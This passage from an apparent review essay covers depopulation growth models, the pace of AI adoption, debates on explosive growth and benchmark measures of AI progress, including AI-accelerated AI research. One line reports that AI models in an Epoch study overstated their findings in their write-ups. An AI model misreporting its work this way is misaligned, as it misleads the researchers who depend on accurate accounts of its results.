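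*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a newer, more optimistic growth model, in which productivity and output can outpace a falling population if the research channel is strong enough. This doesn't necessarily mean lasting growth, since output can outpace population while still shrinking, as long as it shrinks more slowly.

### How delay could make the decline permanent

Jones next lets parents decide how many children to have, instead of setting the rate of population decline outside the model. Parents value their descendants, but raising children takes time they could spend earning. They also ignore the ideas their children might contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. Jones compares their choices with those of an imaginary planner who takes these ideas into account.

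If the planner takes over early, population, knowledge and income all grow forever, an outcome Jones calls the "Expanding Cosmos". If the planner takes over too late, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet, because in the model the number of people who can add to knowledge shrinks while the stock of knowledge never does. Eventually an additional person's ideas are worth so little, relative to what people already know, that the planner has no more reason than parents do to want a larger population.

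In Jones's main example, the chance disappears when knowledge growth drops below about 0.1% a year. He doesn't say when that would be, but his equations imply that if knowledge starts out growing at 1% a year and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, knowledge growth falls to 0.1% after about 240 years, when 30% of the population remains.

Recovery is "impossible" here only in the sense that, after 240 years, the benefits of larger families would no longer justify the sacrifice by the planner's measure of welfare. People could still choose to have them. The sacrifice is large even at the start. In the Expanding Cosmos, people spend 46% of their time raising children, up from an eighth, and income per person grows by only 0.43% a year. Under another common assumption about how people value consumption, with the importance of ideas unchanged, the Expanding Cosmos disappears and the planner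 chooses the Empty Planet from the beginning. The model shows that delay could prevent a recovery, but it is weak evidence for any particular deadline.

### A few centuries of low fertility

In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) address longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future. Longtermists often worry about sudden disasters that might prevent trillions of future people from existing. Geruso and Spears argue that this neglects timing. A good distant future may require many people over the next few hundred years to develop the technology for it, and low fertility could shrink the population too far before that work is done.

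They follow the UN's projection to 2100 and then let fertility settle at various levels now common in parts of the world. Their rough marker of danger is the year annual births fall below 10 million. There were about 140 million births in 2022, and births were last as low as 10 million a year around 800 BC.

| Long-run fertility rate | Births fall below 20 million | Births fall below 10 million |
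|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | 2240 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | 2235 | 2270 |

At a fertility rate of 1.66, the American rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Geruso and Spears don't expect the decline to continue to extinction. They argue that fertility doesn't have to stay low forever to do lasting damage, because a few centuries are enough to make humanity small and vulnerable. They acknowledge that the marker is arbitrary. They say that doubling it would move the dates by "a handful of decades", but at a fertility rate of 1.8 the difference is 165 years.

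They give three reasons why a small population might not be able to keep a complex economy going. With fewer people, workers can't specialize as much, so the economy may still produce toasters but not new vaccines. Fewer people also come up with fewer ideas, an argument that rests partly on Jones. And some costs are the same however many people share them. If an asteroid were approaching, 10 billion people could pay for a rocket programme with a tax of 0.1%. At the same income per person, 10 million people would raise only half as much with a tax of 50%.

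Geruso and Spears accept that artificial wombs, robot nannies or conscious machines could make depopulation harmless. But they ask whether anyone should be confident that these will arrive within 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers has fallen too far, and they warn that "depopulation could win the race." Their deadline is much later than Hanson's. Someone who expects AI in 2120 could dismiss their warning and still have reason to worry about Hanson's, because the world economy might by then have been shrinking for almost 70 years.

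### Whether high-fertility groups would end the decline

Groups with many children could eventually replace those with few, as Alexander suggested using the Amish as an example. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where fertility has exceeded seven children per woman in recent decades, and acknowledges that evolution might eventually favour such groups. In a podcast from the genetic-testing company Orchid, Hanson projects something similar for the Amish, who number about 300,000 in the United States, up from 5,000 a century ago.

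Hanson therefore agrees that the population will recover, but he doesn't think this will keep innovation going. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he argues that such groups keep their birth rates high by staying apart from the wider culture, and that they will probably discard many modern values and technologies. A group that resists innovation falls behind in a growing world, but loses little when there is no innovation to miss. He compares these groups with the early Christians, whose higher fertility helped them come to dominate a declining Roman Empire.

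Geruso and Spears doubt that the takeover will happen within the next few centuries. It requires a group's birth rate to stay high and its children to stay in the group. But birth rates are falling in high-fertility groups too, and some children leave. A high birth rate once meant six children per woman and now often means 2.5. Geruso and Spears cite an estimate by the economist Tom Vogl that in populations with fertility below three, differences in family size between groups raise average fertility by only about 4%. That would raise a rate of 1.66 children per woman to 1.73, still far below replacement. In simulations by another researcher, a small group with consistently high fertility took about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

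The reply is persuasive about ordinary differences between families but less so about the Amish, because a 4% average effect across whole populations is weak evidence about a small group that has kept doubling for a century. The better answer is that even continued doubling would take too long. Suppose the rest of the world starts at 9 billion people and halves every 60 years, while 300,000 Amish double every 20. World population would fall for about 200 years, to a low of 1.2 billion, before Amish growth outweighed the decline elsewhere. If the Amish doubled only every 30 years, the low would come after about 280 years, at 550 million. Other high-fertility groups would bring the recovery sooner, but probably not soon enough to keep research going through the twenty-second century.

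### What changes when machines do research

In Jones's equation, N counts people because only people do research. Suppose that M machines can each do as much research as one person. Research then depends on N + M, and the total can rise while the number of people falls. If the number of machines grows at a rate m, they eventually do almost all the research. For knowledge to grow steadily, A^β must then rise as fast as M^λ, which gives a long-run growth rate of

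g = λm/β.

If λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of machines grows by 10% a year, knowledge grows by about 3.3% a year no matter how few people remain, so there is no longer a ceiling. Jones lists AI among the developments that could keep living standards rising even as the population shrinks, and says his results are not a forecast.

Machines that only help human researchers have a weaker effect, as Alexander argued. Suppose 1% more people raise research effort by 0.9%, while 1% more machines raise it by 0.1%. If the population falls by 1% a year, the number of machines must grow by about 9% a year just to keep research effort constant, and companies might not buy that many. In an addition to *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson includes capital in Jones's model and assumes that companies keep investing only while new machines earn the usual return. With fewer people to work with, each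 machine earns less, so companies buy fewer machines and innovation still stops. Steadily cheaper machines could offset this for a long time, but AI that replaces researchers removes the problem.

Hanson accepts this, writing on Overcoming Bias that the economy can keep growing, with machines replacing the missing people, if human-level AI becomes cheap enough before the decline goes too deep. The cost matters because a machine that does a scientist's work for ten times a scientist's salary would replace few scientists. His forecast of a long pause therefore depends on AI arriving late. Under his middle assumptions, AI that needed 30 years' worth of innovation from 2023 would arrive just as the economy began to shrink, and would prevent the pause. A forecaster who expects cheap human-level AI by 2050 can accept Hanson's and Jones's equations and still reject the conclusion.

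## The view that human institutions set the pace

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, because companies, professions and governments must reorganize before they can make full use of it. Hanson and Alexander, by contrast, both expect powerful AI to change the economy soon after it arrives, though they disagree about when that will be.

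*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, doesn't predict that AI's abilities will stop improving. It says a disappointing new model is no reason to accept its view, or a breakthrough to reject it. Many of the limits it describes lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages that people often group together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption starts when people decide to use the products, but the full benefits come only after people adapt their habits, organizations and rules. Narayanan gives each stage a separate measure and separate obstacles in slides for a World Bank conference.

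| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with and without the tool | Making a capable system reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product well and safely |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic statistics | Changing organizations, laws and norms |

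Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. The language model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models retrieve well. Lawyers also prepare filings and choose strategies, which have no answer key. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tasks that are easiest to test are generally the least like professional work.

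Turning a method into a product can take a long time even if the method works. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself for a few hours and became better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let companies test in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because mistakes on a road are dangerous and each round of testing could go only a little further than the last.

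Narayanan's example of slow adoption is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. The profession is instead projected to grow for decades, and Narayanan knows of no particular ability in which radiologists outperform AI that would explain the growth. The case shows that AI can match people at a job's central task without replacing them. But it is a single case, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs to AI.

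### The lesson of electricity

The main historical evidence is the economist Paul David's study of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who installed electric power gained little efficiency until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Many companies had to experiment to find out what worked.

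If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, a 40-year lag from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 would end in 2062. That is about twenty years before the UN expects the world's population to peak, and a few years after Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to. AI could therefore still transform the economy before the world has lost many people, but that would be too late to help with the ageing of the 2030s and 2040s.

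The lag may also be getting shorter. The International Monetary Fund (2025) calls the gains from computing and communications unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early effects of steam, even though Solow once remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. It concludes that societies have become better at exploiting new technology, which is a good reason not to treat 40 years as a constant. But modern economies have more rules and older systems to work around than Edison's customers did. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

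### How far AI has spread

By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this comparison because a computer cost far more than a free chatbot, and because it doesn't account for how much people use each one. Narayanan's slides put AI's share of working hours at only 0.5 to 3.5%, with a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

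Those figures imply that an hour of work with AI was about 25% more productive than an hour without it. If workers used AI in every hour with the same benefit, productivity would rise once by 25%, about as much as it does in eleven years of ordinary growth at 2% a year. AI of that quality would not be transformative even after everyone had adopted it. A much larger effect would require better AI, or new ways of working that get more out of it.

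AI use has grown since then, but it is still shallow in many workplaces. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau surveys showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

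These numbers fit the prediction of slow adoption, but they would look much the same if AI were not yet good enough for most jobs. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to check whether companies still use people for tasks that AI already does reliably.

Some barriers that look like human habit are also easy to remove. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that making a product available doesn't mean people will use it. Yet they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, a change in product design that didn't require any institution to change.

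### Why the slowest steps set the speed

Growth economists make a related argument about bottlenecks. Suppose a research project requires nine years of reading, designing and analysing, then one year for an experiment that can't be sped up. If AI made the first nine years of work instantaneous, the project would take one year instead of ten, and no further improvement in AI could shorten it.

In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole process becomes

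1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. However large s gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the time that AI eliminates | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A tenfold speed-up is small next to what the AI alone can do, but applied to all research it would still bring a century of progress in a decade. A bottleneck can therefore keep the world changing at its familiar pace only if the slow steps take up much more than a tenth of the time.

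### Clancy and Besiroglu on explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, who researches AI and economic growth, debated how much such bottlenecks would matter if AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do now. Besiroglu put the chance of "explosive growth" at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20%. They defined the term as growth of at least ten times the past century's average rate, or roughly 20% a year, for at least a decade.

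Clancy relies on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing something takes a very large number of tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over half the tasks and the workers they replace stay idle, progress does not speed up, because the other half takes as long as before. If those workers move to the remaining tasks, each task has twice as many people and progress is twice as fast. Automating 90% of the tasks and moving the workers in the same way would make progress ten times as fast, as in the example of the research project.

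The model also shows how automation could continue for a century without accelerating growth. Suppose machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, which frees 1% of the workforce to help with the rest, while discoveries get harder, so each task needs 1% more hours. The two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. At this rate, automating 90% of the tasks takes about 230 years. If machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks each year, reaching 90% would take 22 years, and the freed workers would greatly outnumber those needed to offset the growing difficulty. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up like this or machines learn to do everything.

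Besiroglu thinks the model is too strict, because plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. He conservatively estimates that if AI could do 75% of all tasks, ten times as many "digital workers" would have the same effect as twice as many people. Companies could quickly add that many by buying more chips. He concludes that automation could multiply output by ten or as much as a hundred, even if AI never learned to do the other quarter of tasks.

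His conservative estimate does not support the upper end of that range. A standard formula for output in this situation is

Y = (0.75 × D^ρ + 0.25 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

D is the amount of work done on each automated task, and L is the amount done on each of the others. Both start at 1. The number ρ is more negative the harder it is to substitute one kind of work for the other. If a tenfold increase in D doubles output, ρ is about −2. With this ρ, if D grows without limit and everyone moves to the remaining quarter of the tasks, raising L to 4, output levels off at about eight times its starting level.

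An eightfold increase in output over eleven years would be growth of about 20% a year, which meets the definition of explosive. Over thirty years, it would be only 7% a year. Besiroglu says that automation would have to stretch over something like a century to prevent explosive growth, but that is true only if output can rise much more than eightfold. Faster invention, which the formula leaves out, could supply the additional increase.

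Clancy's main evidence against Besiroglu is that people have automated much already. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the clerks who once did calculations by hand, and these workers moved to other jobs. Yet US growth stayed close to 2% a year for more than a century. Besiroglu answers that each earlier machine automated a small part of production and took engineers a long time to design and fit into existing processes. An AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once, and companies could improve it partly by adding computing power. This difference is plausible, but it depends on AI working well in ordinary companies without much adjustment, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

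### Many small obstacles

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to add up and prevent explosive growth, though he doesn't think any one of them would do so alone. Robots may lag behind software. Many jobs leave no written record for an AI to learn from, so it might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice. Crops and diseases take time to develop, and audiences still pay to see human performers. In politics and advertising, rivals would use much of the extra intelligence to counter each other.

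Sectors without such obstacles might improve explosively and then shrink to a tiny share of the economy. Suppose people spend 20% of their income on something that becomes a hundred times cheaper, and they buy twice as much of it. For every $100 they used to spend, spending on it falls from $20 to $0.40. If they still spend $80 on everything else, its share of their spending is now about 0.5%. Further progress there does little for the economy as a whole, because the slow sectors make up nearly all of it.

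Besiroglu replies that people would find ways to save time if time became the scarce resource. A rocket company could launch dozens of designs at once, instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying another the following year. Simulations could replace some tests, and AI could plan the others to yield more information. Clancy considers these hopes speculative, and designs launched at the same time cannot benefit from one another's results. But even a modest saving matters once everything else is fast. In the example of the ten-year project, shortening the final experiment from a year to six months would raise the speed-up from tenfold to twentyfold.

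Regulation is the obstacle Besiroglu takes most seriously. He finds it plausible that rules could keep growth near its historical rate, but isn't confident that they will. Regulation has arguably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic modification. But he estimates that the cost of training a given AI model falls by about 60% a year. A training run that costs $100 million now would then cost about $10,000 in ten years, and governments could enforce restrictions only by watching a very large number of people. The possible profits would also give companies and countries a strong reason to abolish or evade the rules.

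Clancy points out that the argument about profits assumes AI has already become extremely powerful. If other bottlenecks hold AI back, the pressure to change the rules will be weaker. Regulation is therefore most effective at slowing AI early on, when AI's benefits are still modest and uncertain. By the end of the exchange, Besiroglu recommended putting the probability of explosive growth between 25% and 75%, assuming AI that can do what people do.

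### The view that institutions fall behind

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that people and institutions will stay slow, but argue that technology will speed up anyway. Institutions would then lose control of it more than they would hold it back.

To show what this might be like, they imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

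MacAskill and Moorhouse expect uneven acceleration, because human thought and discussion are hard to speed up and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. They compare uneven acceleration to a century in which technology advances at its normal rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

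MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of progress within a decade is more likely than not. They base this on a calculation of how fast AI research effort could grow, and they give several replies to the bottleneck argument. Overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if particle physics had to wait for new machines. Researchers could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. If experiments were the only scarce resource, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing the best ones.

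The reply about averages is convincing about how much people will know, but much less convincing about how they will live. A hundred years of mathematical progress in ten would not by itself get houses built or old people cared for. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive, which is Clancy's point. They also try a formula in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel and must wait for experiments. They admit that under this formula the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

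Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have moved some way towards the idea that bottlenecks can shift. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues criticized both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Many people end the discussion there, but the researchers ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for example by accepting more evidence from computer simulations. If such reforms succeed, AI's effects will arrive sooner than the history of electricity suggests.

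### Whether AI can improve inside the laboratory

*Lab vs. Life* attributes the disagreement to different views of where AI progress happens. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in a relatively isolated research laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated exchanges between research and real-world use. They argue that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work, which it can do only as fast as people let it.

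In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discussed what evidence would show which of them is right. Cotra, who researches AI risks and forecasts, suggested that a system trained on games, computer code and simulations might learn to handle messy tasks elsewhere with little practice. Narayanan agreed that this would count strongly against his view. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Evidence that AI companies were letting their own systems make broad decisions about staff work and large sums of money would also change his mind.

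Outside institutions can slow AI research only if the work needs something from them. Writing code and running experiments on chips need little cooperation from hospitals or courts, so AI might improve itself quickly while the rest of the economy barely changed. Cotra fears this outcome because the outside world would then encounter a very capable system with little warning. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that the system's effects would still spread gradually, but they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

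### Whether competitors can go around slow institutions

Cotra also distinguishes between the last adopters of AI and the first. The most cautious hospitals and law firms determine when AI will have taken over every job. A single user could cause the first drastic effect, especially a criminal who ignores the rules that slow everyone else. Transformative AI falls between these extremes because the whole economy has to change, but not everyone in it has to agree.

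Competition can force cautious companies to adopt AI. Cotra imagines chief executives who are in charge only on paper, because every rival lets AI make its decisions. Narayanan expects something similar, but over decades. Competition can also waste the gains from AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor observe in legal services and science. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer arguments, the court has more to read and the case may not end any sooner.

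MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country whose government is willing to waive slow permits could soon have most of the world's industry. In their example, automated factories build more automated factories, doubling their number about every two and a half years. If the rest of the world's industry grew by 3% a year, a country that began with 1% of the total would overtake the rest combined after about 19 years. A country that began with 10% would take nine. Other governments would see this coming and could copy the policy or block imports from that country.

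Competition from countries with lax rules has the most effect on goods that can cross borders. A country with strict rules could import robots from a country with lax ones, but its own authorities would still decide whether those robots may nurse patients. Care for the old depends on such decisions, so the sectors hurt most by a shrinking workforce may also be among the hardest for foreign competitors to enter.

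## How near transformative AI is

Every view described so far depends on when very capable AI will exist, and slow courts and hospitals can hold it back only after that. By December 2026 there were fairly good measurements of how fast AI was improving, but none directly gives a date.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) is a poor guide to several years of progress, because models soon answer almost every question correctly and their scores stop rising. The research group Epoch AI addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

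The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, D, and another, α, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

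1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results it has. It can place two models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale, as long as other models were tested on both benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses an arbitrary scale, set by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one, according to Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. That is 24 points above GPT-5 after 15 months, or about 19 points a year. Progress seems to have sped up, although a rate taken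 from two models is less reliable than a fitted trend.

On a benchmark where ten points raise a model's score from 50% to 90%, ten points multiply the odds of success by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1. Another ten points would raise the odds to 81:1, or about 99%. At 14 points a year, models would go from 50% to 96% in one year, and the benchmark could hardly measure further progress after that.

No point on the scale marks transformative AI. At 14 points a year, the record would reach 200 in late 2028 and 300 in late 2035, but nobody knows whether either score would be enough. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number". A single scale also can't show when models as a whole overtake people, because their strengths differ. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and little better than chance on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse.

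The index also doesn't measure much of what makes someone useful at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade on these tasks was 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2's. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

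### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It pays skilled engineers to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people needed. The model's "time horizon" is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

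| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every four months from the first row to the last. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, also gives a doubling time of four months.

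Time-horizon estimates for the newest models are very uncertain because METR's original task set contains few long tasks. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks, which led to an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

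The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But with a doubling every four months, an error that large would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months.

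The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in mid-2026 and a whole research project takes a working year of 2,000 hours. The project is 125 times as long as the horizon, so the horizon would have to double about seven times to reach it. If the trend continued, that would happen in late 2028 at four months per doubling, or in mid-2030 at seven.

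But a horizon of a year would not mean AI could do everything a person does in a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. The human times also come from people new to the project, not from experienced staff. AI also fails often on tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

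### What happens on real research tasks

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own work, and these are less impressive than the benchmark results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents do well at monitoring the training of new models but fail at about three quarters of the complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

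The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the benchmark horizon at 80% success is 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI for equivalent models, and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best model of 1 September, he derives a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure. By his numbers, OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less. He adds that this horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

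Some of the gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks that staff assign are impossible because of missing data or a mistaken premise, no agent can exceed an 80% success rate at any task length. Impossible tasks affect the 50% threshold less, and the agents come close to that threshold on tasks of two to four hours. That is still well below the 12 hours METR estimated for a model released in February. Naam's evidence is a good reason to expect AI to be less useful in practice than benchmarks imply, but five months of data from one company are weak evidence about the long-run trend.

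METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving, and METR now rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

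### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, past trends will underestimate future progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether this is happening. Over eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount.

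*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

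The estimate varies widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

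A small experiment suggests that newer models save researchers time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned one of two models and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, so it can't show how much faster research as a whole has become.

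*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, lists as its first finding that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the laboratory. Yet on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements could both be true if AI does much of the work but each further improvement gets harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. AI writes more than three quarters of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

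OpenAI is more confident. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and it expects research as a whole to speed up less than coding.

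Choosing a research direction seems to be harder for AI than doing the engineering. Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their findings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the questions' original researchers rejected both results.

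Neither study used the strongest models of December 2026. The two newer models Epoch tested did better, although they had already been exposed to the method. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's later Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. There is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up parts of AI research, but much weaker evidence that it can do the whole job.

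### Proofs of famous conjectures

Recent results in mathematics show how far AI can get without new human ideas at each step. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, as Retraction Watch reported. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

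Later results concerned some of the best-known questions in the field. OpenAI's AI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof, though Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that the proof gave too little credit to the earlier human work it rests on. In November, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of AI. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which quantities a computer can calculate efficiently. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

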